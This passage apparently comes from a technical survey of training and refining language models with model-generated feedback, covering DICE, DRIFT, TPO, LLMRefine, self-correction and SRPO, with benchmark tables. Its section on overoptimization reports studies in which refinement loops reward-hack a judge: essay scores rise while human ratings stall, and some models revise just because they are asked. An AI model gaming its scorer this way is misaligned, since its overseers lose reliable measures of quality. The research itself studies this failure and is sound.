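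A policy can also do all the labelling itself. The 2024 paper *Self-Rewarding Language Models* introduced a loop in which the policy writes several responses, scores them using a judging prompt, and then trains on the resulting preference pairs with DPO. The hope is that a better policy will also be a better judge, so each round improves the labels for the next.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, avoid the judging prompt. Their method, DICE, starts with a policy that has already completed a round of DPO and reuses its implicit reward. In each round, the policy writes 16 responses to every prompt. DICE gives each response the score

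β log[π(y|x)/π_prev(y|x)] − α|y|,

where π is the latest policy, π_prev is the version before its most recent round of training, |y| is the length of the response in characters and α sets the penalty for length. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses form a preference pair.

Without the length penalty, the implicit reward strongly favours long answers, and the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues picked the value of α that made the two lengths most similar, which cut the average difference to 21 characters. They then replaced some of the new pairs with pairs from the original preference data, a technique called experience replay.

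The table compares two rounds of DICE with other ways to continue training the same policies. The figures are length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Method | Zephyr-7B, round 1 | Zephyr-7B, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-DPO, round 1 | Llama-3-8B-DPO, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More DPO on the original pairs | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
| Policy prompted to judge its responses | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
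| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

Zephyr started at 12.7% and Llama at 18.2%. DICE gave the best results for both models, but the comparison with prompted self-judging doesn't isolate the quality of the labels, because DICE also corrects for length. In Zephyr's first round, the win rates before adjusting for length were 17.7% for DICE and 17.8% for the prompted judge. For Llama, DICE was ahead both with and without the length adjustment. The team suggests that the prompted judge's whole-number scores from 0 to 5 were too coarse to distinguish between good responses.

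The DICE rounds need no outside labeller, but their labels still depend on GPT-4, because the implicit reward comes from DPO on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled. A GPT-4 model also judges AlpacaEval. DICE therefore mainly extracts more from GPT-4's earlier judgements. This fits Swamy and colleagues' account, in which on-policy sampling helps turn a scoring rule into a policy without adding information about preferences.

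Chen and colleagues also checked the labels against GPT-4o on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of the pairs, compared with 62.4% for a separate reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on about nine times as much. The test probably favours the implicit reward, because the pairs came from DICE's training data, which contains the responses that this reward scored highest and lowest, where its preferences are clearest. The result may therefore not contradict the finding that separate reward models generalise better.

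### How a shared error grows

A policy that labels its own responses tends to make the same errors when judging as when writing. Suppose people have no preference between detailed and concise answers, and the policy initially writes each half the time. A first round of DPO happens to make detailed answers twice as likely as concise ones, so the implicit reward now ranks detailed answers higher. Because the labels are binary, even this slight preference makes the detailed answer the winner in every pair that contains one of each.

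If the next round increases the DPO margin between the two kinds of answer by 0.1, with β = 0.1, the odds of a detailed answer grow by a factor of e, about 2.7. The share of detailed answers rises from 67% to 84%, and to 94% after another such round. Over the two rounds, the chance that two fresh responses differ in this way falls from 44% to 12%, so outside labellers who joined at this stage would see few comparisons that could reveal the problem.

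In the DICE experiments, after one round without the length penalty or replay, Zephyr's answers averaged 2,570 characters and its length-controlled win rate was 13.3%, hardly above the starting value. Adding the penalty raised the win rate to 18.9%. Doubling the penalty made answers much too short and reduced the win rate to 14.4%.

Replaying old preference pairs reduces the influence of new errors. Without the length penalty, using old pairs for half of the data raised Zephyr's first-round win rate from 13.3% to 15.9%. The penalty alone raised it to 18.9%, and adding old pairs then raised it only to 19.0%, so correcting the known length bias helped more in that round. Over two rounds, an equal mixture of old and new pairs gave the best result of the five proportions tested with Zephyr. The replayed pairs came from UltraFeedback, so they could restore GPT-4's original judgements but not correct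 them. Chen and colleagues found no further improvement after three rounds.

D2PO tests contamination by self-made labels in a more controlled way. In one version, the policy's own implicit reward labelled the extra pairs. Training failed to converge on two tasks and did poorly on the word task. A separate copy of the model, trained with the same DPO loss but only on true labels, worked about as well as an ordinary reward model. This suggests that the problem was training the labeller on its own mistakes, rather than using an implicit reward. Self-labelling did best on the fourth task, where the true reward had the same form as the implicit reward, a difference between two models' log-probabilities.

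### When the two responses become too similar

Even when a model labels its own responses accurately, the comparisons can become less useful as it improves. Its rejected responses also get better, so the gap between its best and worst samples may shrink. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reward gap of 0.1 gives the better response only a 52.5% chance of being preferred, which makes the label almost random. The DPO update also shrinks when the two responses are nearly identical, because it depends on the difference between the gradients of their log-probabilities.

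*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier attempts to deal with these problems. *Temporal Self-Rewarding* takes the chosen and rejected responses from different stages of training, so that they don't improve together. *CREAM* adds a term to the training objective that favours consistent preference labels. A consistency check can catch labels that fluctuate from one round to the next, but it would miss a stable bias.

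DRIFT uses complaints from real users as an outside signal. Its data come from conversations with ChatGPT, in which GPT-4 identified signs of dissatisfaction. About 12% of conversations contained such signs, more than twice the share that contained signs of satisfaction. The reply that disappointed the user is the rejected response in every round. The current policy generates the chosen response, given the complaint and an instruction to improve. Because the rejected response stays the same, the contrast between the two doesn't have to shrink as the policy improves.

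The team compared DRIFT with an iterative version of DPO in which the policy generated both responses and was given the complaint only when generating the chosen one. Both methods started from a policy trained on 491 examples of a poor reply followed by a satisfactory one. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after two rounds on the full dataset, including scores on WildBench, a benchmark of difficult real requests.

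| Stage or method | WildBench score | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.7 | 37.7% | 39.7% |
| After the 491 initial examples | 49.1 | 42.7% | 42.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 46.2 | 35.8% | 37.1% |
| DRIFT | 51.7 | 46.6% | 42.7% |

Iterative DPO made the policy worse, while DRIFT improved it. But most of DRIFT's length-controlled gain over the original model came from the initial examples, and the two DRIFT rounds added only 0.7 points. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the length-controlled win rate was slightly lower after the two rounds. The WildBench results are stronger evidence for DRIFT, though WildBench's prompts come from the same collection of conversations as the training data.

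DRIFT also assumes, without checking, that the new response is better than the old one. This is plausible when the policy has just read the user's complaint. In the safety experiments in *More is Less*, a similar rule that always rejected the policy's own response gave poor results. Rejecting a reply that a user disliked, as DRIFT does, is less risky, but users sometimes complain about a correct answer or a justified refusal.

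### Adjusting labels for a known bias

If a developer already knows which irrelevant feature attracts a labeller, the training loss can allow for it. Ferrara and colleagues add a bias term to DPO. Let m be the usual DPO margin, let Δ be 1 if only the chosen response has the feature, −1 if only the rejected one has it and 0 otherwise, and let θ be the strength of the labeller's bias. The loss becomes

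−log σ(m + θΔ).

Training estimates θ together with the policy. With m = 0.3 and θ = 1, a win for the response with the feature has a gradient weight of 0.21, compared with 0.43 in ordinary DPO, because the bias already explains part of the result. A win for the other response, against the bias, has a weight of 0.67.

To test this, the researchers added signatures to UltraFeedback responses and simulated 60 annotators who, on average, favoured responses signed with names associated with women. Before training, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model used such names about 50% of the time. Ordinary DPO raised this to 96%, while the adjusted version raised it to 54–55%. Across two models and two deliberately introduced biases, the adjustment removed 81% to 95% of the shift caused by ordinary DPO. With the real annotators in MultiPref, it removed about half of the extra response length that DPO had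 caused.

The 96% figure also shows how strongly a single round of DPO can amplify a labelling bias. In theory, a bias of θ multiplies the odds of the favoured feature by exp(θ/β) if the policy absorbs it completely, which is about 22,000 when θ = 1 and β = 0.1. Training normally stops long before that point, but the policy can still come to produce the feature almost every time when the labels favour it only modestly.

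This adjustment is limited because preference labels can show how annotators' biases differ but not how much bias they all share, as Ferrara and colleagues prove. If every annotator favours long answers, the labels look the same whether length is a bias or a real advantage. By default, the method keeps the feature about as common as it was in the reference policy, but a developer can set another target. The method corrects only the features that the developer names.

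The problem is worse for a single AI judge, because there is no second annotator to compare it with, though the experiments did not test this case. The researchers suggest estimating the shared bias from a small set of judgements by people known to be unbiased. To do this, a developer using model-generated labels would keep some human comparisons of the current policy's responses, using pairs that differ in the suspected feature but are as similar as possible in quality.

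## Using feedback to improve a response while it is being produced

Feedback can improve a single response without changing the model's weights. Preference training does change them, so any error in the labels can affect all the model's later responses. To improve a single response, the policy writes something, a scorer or critic assesses it, and the assessment influences what the policy writes next. The improvement applies only to that response, so the computation must be repeated for each request. Some methods assess the response after each token or reasoning step, and others have the policy rewrite a complete draft.

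### Scoring partial responses

In feedback-guided decoding, a scorer rates each candidate for the next piece of text, which may be a token, a sentence or a reasoning step. The system can then adjust the policy's probabilities. If p(c) is the policy's probability for candidate c and s(c) is its score, the new probability is

p′(c) ∝ p(c) · exp(s(c)/β).

A smaller β gives the scorer more influence. This has the same form as the exact solution behind DPO, but it applies to one piece of the response at a time.

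Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe together. The policy has a 70% probability of opening with "Yes" and a 30% probability of opening with "It depends on the dose". The scorer rates these openings 0.2 and 1.2. The probability of the cautious opening rises from 30% to 54% with β = 1, and to 76% with β = 0.5. A system that selects the best-scoring step instead of adjusting probabilities would always choose the cautious opening.

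The scorer has to rate a partial response by how it is likely to end, which is difficult for a reward model trained on complete responses. The average reward of the possible continuations isn't always the right score, even when it is predicted perfectly. Suppose every continuation of one opening has a reward of 1, while continuations of another have rewards of 2 or −2 equally often. The first opening has the higher average, but with β = 1, the exact solution multiplies its probability by only 2.7 and the second's by 3.8, because guidance later in the response can still steer towards the continuations with a reward of 2. If there is no later guidance, the first opening is the better choice.

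*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) cites methods that score single tokens, longer segments or branches of a search tree. Longer pieces need fewer scores. Rating ten candidates for every token of a 300-token response takes 3,000 scores, while rating ten for each of 15 sentences takes 150. Best-of-N sampling scores only complete responses, so ten samples need ten scores.

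### Criticism of reasoning steps

A score can rank candidate responses but doesn't identify their errors. In *REFINER*, Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues (2023) trained a critic to identify errors in a model's intermediate reasoning. For a mathematical word problem, the model first writes an equation. The critic reads the problem and the equation, then reports, for example, that one of the operators is incorrect. The model uses this feedback and its earlier attempt to write a new equation.

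The team created training data for the critic without human criticism. They altered correct equations by changing or removing numbers and operators, and recorded the type of error as the feedback. The main version of REFINER also fine-tunes the model that solves the problems, but the team tested the critic with GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT without changing their weights. The table gives accuracy on two sets of word problems. In Self-Refine, the model criticises its own answers.

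| Method | GPT-3.5, SVAMP | ChatGPT, SVAMP | GPT-3.5, GSM8K | ChatGPT, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step answer | 67.1% | 68.2% | 63.5% | 74.1% |
| Self-Refine | 67.6% | 68.2% | 63.8% | 74.7% |
| REFINER's critic | 70.6% | 71.4% | 66.2% | 75.9% |
| Majority vote over several answers | 69.5% | 70.4% | 65.5% | 76.1% |
| Majority vote and REFINER's critic | 72.1% | 72.5% | 67.2% | 78.1% |

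The critic had only 220 million parameters but helped much more than the large models' own criticism did. It also identified errors more accurately than GPT-3.5. On word problems, 69.5% of its messages were exactly right, compared with 63.5% of GPT-3.5's. A majority vote over repeated samples did nearly as well as the critic, but combining the two worked best, so the critic contributed something that repeated sampling did not.

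Better reasoning steps didn't always lead to better answers. On artificial logic puzzles, the critic raised the share of GPT-3.5's steps that were exactly right from 14.3% to 21.1%, but the accuracy of its conclusions rose only from 40.6% to 42.1%. Replacing more than half of the feedback with random messages significantly reduced the accuracy of a fine-tuned model that had learned to rely on a perfect critic. Each critic also works on only one kind of task, because it learns a fixed list of errors.

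### From Self-Refine to LLMRefine

In Self-Refine, introduced in 2023, one model writes a complete draft, criticises it and rewrites it, and can repeat the process several times. Because the method needs no separate critic, a developer can use it for almost any task.

Some of the early gains from self-refinement came from the prompts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated a Self-Refine experiment in which a model had to write text using a given list of concepts. With the original prompts, refinement raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the feedback prompt explained the task more fully than the prompt for the first draft. When the team moved that information into the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1 while using seven calls.

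*LLMRefine* (Xu, Deutsch and colleagues, 2023) replaced self-criticism with feedback from a model trained on errors that people had marked in text. This model lists the location, type and severity of each error, and PaLM 2 uses the list to revise its draft. The table compares this feedback with less detailed feedback after one revision. The translation scores come from MetricX, an automatic measure of translation quality, and the other two from ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure.

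| Feedback | English to German | Chinese to English | Long answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, no revision | 83.1 | 75.3 | 17.6 | 28.7 |
| Instruction to improve the draft | 78.9 | 75.6 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| Whether the draft contains an error | 83.3 | 75.7 | 21.6 | 29.1 |
| Location, type and severity of errors | 83.5 | 75.9 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

The instruction to improve every draft made German translations much worse. Almost all of the decline came from revising translations in which the error model found no errors. On the 23% of translations with a detected error, the same instruction raised the score slightly, from 77.0 to 77.1. Much of the benefit of feedback in this task therefore came from identifying which drafts not to revise. Detailed feedback mattered far more for long answers, where the error model found a problem in almost every draft.

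Human translators confirmed the improvement on German translations with detected errors. They preferred the LLMRefine version to the first draft in 38% of cases and the first draft in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. Only about 30% of the characters the error model marked matched those marked by people, but revisions based on its feedback scored within 0.3 points of revisions based on professional annotations.

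A revision can introduce new errors, so Xu and colleagues also studied when to accept one. They used simulated annealing, a search method that sometimes accepts a worse version early on to avoid getting stuck. It accepts a revision with probability

min(1, exp[(new score − old score)/(nT)]),

where n is a constant and the temperature T falls after each round. With their settings of n = 4 and an initial T of 0.8, a revision that scores one point lower has a 73% chance of acceptance at first and about 45% by the tenth round. For a revision that scores five points lower, the chance falls from 21% to 2%. After five rounds, translators preferred the results to those from accepting only improvements by 31% to 22%.

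### Test-time preference optimization

LLMRefine needs a critic trained on detailed human annotations. Test-time preference optimization (TPO), which Li and colleagues introduced in January 2025, needs only an ordinary reward model, because the policy turns the scores into written criticism. It works as follows:

1. Sample several responses to the prompt from the policy, five by default.
2. Score each response with a reward model and store it.
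3. Give the policy the highest- and lowest-scoring stored responses, and ask it to explain why one did better.
4. Ask the policy to turn this critique into instructions for improvement.
5. Generate a new set of responses that follow the instructions, score and store them, and return to step 3.

After a fixed number of rounds, the system returns the highest-scoring response from any round.

In one example, a user asks for good universities for studying robotics. The reward model gives the best response a score of −0.3 and the worst −6.5. According to the policy's critique, the best response describes several universities while the worst names only MIT. The instructions then suggest adding details such as job placement rates and links with industry.

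Li and colleagues call the critique a "textual loss" and the instructions a "textual gradient", by analogy with training, but the method calculates no derivatives. The reward model outputs only scores, so the policy's critique is a guess at the reasons for them. The critique may be wrong, but the next round of scores partly checks it.

The experiments used three policies: a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with supervised fine-tuning only, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, and the 22-billion-parameter Mistral-Small-Instruct. The team also trained the first model with DPO on pairs of its own responses, labelled by the same reward model that guided TPO. Training and refinement can be usefully compared because they had the same source of preferences. The TPO results below use two rounds of five responses after the initial five, except for the run marked "long", which used five rounds of 20.

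| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2.0, unadjusted | Arena-Hard | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, supervised only | 27.8% | 16.8% | 44.1% | 61.8% |
| The same, with DPO | 32.3% | 23.1% | 50.4% | 63.4% |
| The same, with TPO | 33.0% | 40.5% | 69.7% | 71.2% |
| The same, with long TPO | 37.8% | 55.7% | 77.5% | 71.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 36.9% | 34.9% | 59.0% | 66.4% |
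| The same, with TPO | 39.1% | 48.5% | 69.5% | 71.6% |
| Mistral-Small-Instruct | 45.7% | 38.5% | 53.8% | 57.6% |
| The same, with TPO | 53.4% | 60.5% | 72.2% | 62.2% |

TPO improved every score. But for the supervised Llama model, it raised the unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate by 23.7 points and the length-controlled rate by only 5.2, so much of the gain probably came from longer answers. The Arena-Hard win rates are also not adjusted for length. The mathematics results are more convincing because each answer is either right or wrong. Accuracy on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones, rose slightly for all three policies.

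Contrasting good and bad responses seems to help. A simpler version, which repeatedly revised the best response without showing the policy a worse one, also improved the supervised model, but by less from the second round onwards. It added little for models that had already had preference training.

The method also needs a policy that can interpret the feedback. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average reward of the new responses fell from round to round.

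### The price of refining every response

Li and colleagues estimate that TPO takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per request, where one PFLOP is 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations. This is roughly 0.013% of the approximately 72,840 PFLOPs used to train the 70B model with DPO. However, training happens only once, so TPO uses more computation in total after about 8,000 requests. TPO therefore suits rare tasks, or preferences that change too often for retraining to be worthwhile. For a service that handles far more requests, DPO takes much less computation.

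Refinement also makes users wait, because each round depends on the one before. Best-of-N sampling is an alternative that can generate all its responses at once.

### Combining several drafts

TPO bases each critique on two responses, even though the others may have useful features. *Textual Self-Attention Network* (Mo, Ruan and colleagues, 2026; first appeared November 2025) describes a successor, TSAN, which tries to combine the best parts of several responses. A language model analyses the strengths and weaknesses of the four highest-scoring drafts in writing. It uses this analysis to write a combined response, then criticises that response and generates four more. The reward model scores them all, and the best four drafts go into the next round.

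TSAN takes its name from attention, the operation a language model uses to weigh different parts of its input. TSAN replaces the numerical weights with written analysis, so it only loosely resembles attention.

Results for the supervised Llama 70B model were mixed. After three rounds, TSAN scored higher than TPO on a newer version of Arena-Hard (8.4% vs. 6.0%) but lower on MATH-500 (28.2% vs. 32.0%). The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates were 18.6% for TSAN and 18.0% for TPO. With gpt-oss 20B, a newer open model from OpenAI, TSAN did better on all the benchmarks. Its length-controlled win rate was 67.9%, compared with 63.9% for TPO and 61.6% without refinement. TSAN also improved the reward of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's responses over the first few rounds, where TPO had failed. A small model may find it easier to compare complete drafts than to follow abstract criticism.

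These scores are not comparable with those in the TPO paper. Mo and colleagues compressed the Llama 70B models to 4-bit precision, but that can't explain all the differences. They don't describe Mistral-Small as compressed, yet it scored 27.6% on MATH-500 before refinement, compared with 57.6% in the TPO paper. The two teams must have tested the models differently.

TSAN uses about 11.8 PFLOPs per request, 27% more than TPO. Over three rounds, it also chooses the best of about 19 responses. Mo and colleagues don't compare TSAN with best-of-19 sampling in their main experiments, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining drafts rather than from choosing among many responses.

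### Refinement compared with more samples

Any method that generates several responses and returns the best one benefits from selection, even if its criticism is useless. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing TPO with best-of-N sampling on 100 randomly chosen prompts from three benchmarks. TPO generated 15 responses per prompt and, according to a GPT-4 judge, won 65.2% of comparisons with best-of-30 and 57.5% with best-of-60.

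The comparison matched neither the number of samples nor the amount of computation, but the computation can be roughly estimated. A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 70B model uses about 0.29 PFLOPs to write a response of 2,048 tokens, the maximum length in the DPO training data. The 9.3 PFLOPs used for TPO would be enough to generate about 32 such responses. Best-of-30 therefore uses roughly as much computation as TPO, and TPO clearly outperformed it. The estimate is sensitive to response length, and TPO's lead over best-of-60 is less certain because there were so few prompts.

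On one dataset, four rounds of five responses reached about the same reward as two rounds of 15. Including the initial samples, the four-round setup used 25 responses and the two-round setup used 45, so adding rounds used samples more efficiently than sampling more responses per round.

Comparing methods with the same number of responses gave a different result when models had no reward model to guide them. Huang and colleagues tested multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticise one another's answers, on school mathematics problems. Debate scored 83.2% with six responses and 83.0% with nine, while a majority vote scored 85.3% and 88.2%. Debate helped mainly by producing several answers, and voting used those answers better than discussion did.

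### What models can do when told what is missing

TPO relies on the policy's ability to act on feedback about flaws it would not have found on its own. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability with 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements for a good answer, and GPT-4.1 checks whether a response meets them.

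The models had up to five attempts at each problem. In one condition, they received no feedback and could decide when to stop revising. In the guided condition, the feedback listed the requirements their previous response had missed. In the partially guided condition, it listed only some of these requirements, to test whether the models could find the others.

Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 31.3%, a gain of 1.8 points over its first attempt, and GPT-5 reached 29.1%. DeepSeek-R1's score fell by 0.1 points, even though its training encourages it to check its own reasoning. With full feedback, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 79.7 points and reached 98.4%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 28.7 points, which fits TPO's failure with the same model.

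These results strongly support the premise, but the guided test is easier than TPO's setting. Its feedback states the requirements that the judge will check, whereas TPO's policy has to infer them from which response scored higher. The experiment shows that strong models can correct problems once they know about them, but not that a reward score gives them enough information to do so. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) had already drawn the same distinction for reasoning, where models could fix an error once they knew its location.

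### Self-correction without outside information

If finding errors is the main difficulty, a model that only rereads its own answer should gain little. Huang and colleagues asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again, for up to two rounds, and found that accuracy could even fall.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
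| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, school mathematics | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

Earlier studies had reported large gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, a model keeps every correct answer and retries only the wrong ones. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions to 89.7%. But each question has five options, so two random guesses among the four remaining options would correct half of the wrong answers and raise accuracy to 87.9%. Most of the improvement therefore required no ability to recognise or understand an error.

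Whether self-correction helps depends on two rates. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that the model fixes and b the share of correct answers that it breaks. Accuracy rises only if

(1 − a) · f > a · b.

A model that starts at 95% accuracy and corrects half of its errors will lose accuracy overall if it also changes more than 2.6% of its correct answers to wrong ones. Accurate models therefore need to identify their correct answers very reliably.

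Newer work finds that this is possible on some tasks. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested models from 2025 and early 2026 on several benchmarks. In SAT problems, the model looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which can be very hard to find but easy to check. BBEH contains difficult reasoning problems, and Humanity's Last Exam contains expert-level questions. The table gives accuracy before and after self-correction, using the multiple-choice parts of these last two benchmarks.

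| Model | SAT | BBEH | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 34.6% → 65.0% | 27.8% → 26.5% | 9.5% → 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% → 93.6% | 35.0% → 34.5% | 11.0% → 13.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% → 92.7% | 39.0% → 42.8% | 13.5% → 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% → 82.9% | 42.0% → 47.8% | 16.5% → 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro (version 3 or 2.5) | 97.0% → 100% | 84.0% → 85.1% | 34.2% → 35.4% |

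The SAT gains are large because the model can check its answer against the formula. The models seldom replaced a correct assignment with a wrong one. SAT is a clear case of the generation-verification gap that Swamy and colleagues use to explain the benefits of online training. Within BBEH, self-correction also helped more on tasks that two language-model judges rated as easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

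The gains on Humanity's Last Exam are less impressive than they look. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite changed about half of its correct answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still rose because it had so many wrong answers to correct. If the questions had five options, random guessing would score 20%, so a model that starts below this level could improve just by guessing again.

Self-correction also used two or three calls where the baseline used one, and Stav and colleagues did not test whether independent samples would have helped as much with the same number of calls. For SAT, a model could generate several assignments and check each one. The self-correction results qualify the earlier conclusion that models can't correct themselves, but mainly for tasks where the prompt contains everything needed to check an answer. In RefineBench, the model doesn't see the checklist, so it has to work out what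 a good answer requires.

Some models revise too readily. In Codenames, a word game with one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. A very high revision rate suggests that the model is responding to the request for changes rather than to the quality of its answer.

### When the score rises but quality does not

Repeated refinement can cause overoptimization even though no weights change. Suppose a judge adds one point for every vivid detail in an essay, while the benefit to readers from d details is d − 0.2d². If the policy adds one detail per round, the benefit to readers rises by 1.2 over the first two rounds, stays level in the third, and returns to its starting value after the fifth, by which time the judge's score has risen by 5.

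Selecting among sampled responses can have a similar effect without any rewriting. If a reward model's scores combine true quality with independent errors of equal variance, on average only half of the top-scoring response's lead reflects better quality. The other half is error, and taking more samples increases both.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, tested this with 23 college application essays written by people. GPT-3.5 acted as both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and the author rewrote it. Three human readers with a background in the humanities scored each version using the same criteria, without seeing any other version of that essay.

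The judge and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the rewritten essays much higher than the readers did. Human scores fell in the last round, while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation. For depth, detail and style, human scores levelled off after one round or later declined.

A second GPT-3.5 judge, which received each essay without the earlier conversation, gave scores close to the human ones. This is hard to reconcile with the researchers' suggestion that the author and judge drifted towards text that exploits the same weaknesses in the model, because such text should also have raised the second judge's scores. A simpler explanation is that the first judge gave higher scores because the earlier conversation showed that the author had followed its advice.

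The conversation history did affect the results. When the author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, the judge's scores were clearly higher than people's, and the gap was larger with three shared rounds than with one. When they saw different numbers of rounds, the gap was not statistically significant. Each condition had only 23 essays, so this is limited evidence that giving the author and judge different histories prevents the problem.

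GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds, so the problem may be less severe in stronger models. None of the studies considered here repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026.

TPO's reward model scores each response without seeing the critiques, so it can't reward the policy for following advice. It can still give higher scores for features such as length. After Mo and colleagues applied five rounds of TSAN to Qwen-3-Plus, a commercial model, its unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate rose from 68.4% to 71.7%, but its length-controlled win rate fell from 65.1% to 57.6%. A developer can detect this kind of problem by having people, or a judge not used in the refinement, compare the first and final drafts without knowing which is which.

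## Training models on responses improved by feedback

Refining a response helps with only one request, but training can make the improvement lasting. Developers collect drafts, critiques and revisions, and use them to train the policy to write better responses from the prompt alone.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, tested a simple version on summaries of online posts. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, summarised 100 posts. The researchers wrote a critique of each summary, and InstructGPT used it to write 20 revisions of that summary. For each summary, an embedding model, which represents texts as vectors to compare their meanings, picked the revision closest to the critique. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the 100 chosen revisions.

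Human evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to human-written ones 51% of the time, compared with 44% for GPT-3 fine-tuned on InstructGPT's first drafts. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so this is weak evidence that the critiques improved the trained model. But the critiques clearly improved the revisions. About 72% of the chosen revisions included at least one point from the critique, compared with 15% of revisions that InstructGPT wrote without seeing the critique.

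In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in the same year, a language model writes both the critiques and the revisions, guided by a list of human-written principles. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, note that the method generates both fine-tuning data and preference data from these principles. The revisions serve as examples to imitate, and a model produces the preference data by comparing responses.

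### Learning to answer and to improve an answer

Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization*, train a model to revise without using any written critiques. Their method, SRPO, needs only ordinary preference pairs. It trains a writer π(y|x), which answers the prompt, and an improver π†(y′|y, x), which sees the prompt and a draft y and writes a revision y′. The objective is

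min over π, max over π† of E[ p(y′ ≻ y | x) − β · KL(π† ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) ],

where p(y′ ≻ y | x) is the probability that people prefer the revision to the draft. The improver tries to beat the draft, and the writer tries to produce drafts that even the best improver can hardly beat. The KL terms penalise both for drifting from the reference model.

For a given draft, the best improver is

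π†*(y′|y, x) = π_ref(y′|y, x) · exp(p(y′ ≻ y | x)/β) / Z(y, x).

The constant Z(y, x) is large when the draft is easy to improve. The best writer assigns each draft a probability proportional to its reference probability divided by this constant, so π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)/Z(y, x). Neither solution depends on how often each response appears in the dataset, but IPO's does because IPO scores a response by its average result against the other responses in the data. DPO's solution also depends on these frequencies when preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model.

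Choi and colleagues show the difference with three responses. A beats B 99% of the time, while C beats A 70% of the time and B 75% of the time, so C is the best choice. In a balanced dataset, C also has the best average record. If 70% of the responses in the dataset are B, however, A has the best record because it almost always beats B. With β = 1 and equal reference probabilities, the formulas give these policies:

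| Response | IPO, balanced data | IPO, mostly B | SRPO, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36.2% | 39.2% | 35.5% |
| B | 25.7% | 25.6% | 25.7% |
| C | 38.2% | 35.2% | 38.8% |

When Choi and colleagues trained on 10,000 sampled pairs, DPO and IPO both switched to A on the skewed data, while SRPO still favoured C. SRPO protects against uneven data, but it could not learn that C was good if C never appeared in a pair.

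In the main language experiment, one LLaMA-7B model both wrote and revised summaries. The team trained it on human comparisons of summaries of online posts, then tested it on news articles. GPT-4 preferred the model's fifth revision to the human-written summary 90% of the time, 15 points more than for DPO. The advantage was smaller on online posts. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, SRPO beat DPO and IPO by 4 points without revision and by 6 points after one revision. The 4-point lead is better evidence of improved first attempts, since the 90% figure was measured after five rounds of revision.

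### Three uses of a critique

Suppose a user asks how many days there are from 28 February to 3 March 2024. The policy's draft is "February has 28 days, so the answer is 3." A critic points out that 2024 is a leap year, and the policy writes a revision: "February has 29 days, so the answer is 4."

A developer can train the policy to imitate the revision when given the original prompt. This raises the revision's probability but does not use the draft.

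Alternatively, the developer can train the model with DPO or a similar loss, using the revision as the chosen response and the draft as the rejected one. DRIFT does this, with replies that disappointed real users as the rejected responses.

Another method trains the policy on the draft alone, using a self-teacher, which is the same model with the critique added to its prompt. The self-teacher calculates how likely each token of the draft is given the critique, without generating any text. Suppose that after "February has", the policy gives "28" a probability of 80% and "29" a probability of 15%, while the self-teacher gives them 10% and 85%. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards the self-teacher's. It changes the probabilities of "February has" very little, because the critique has no bearing on those words.

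| Use | Text in the update | Did the policy write it from the prompt alone? |
|---|---|---|
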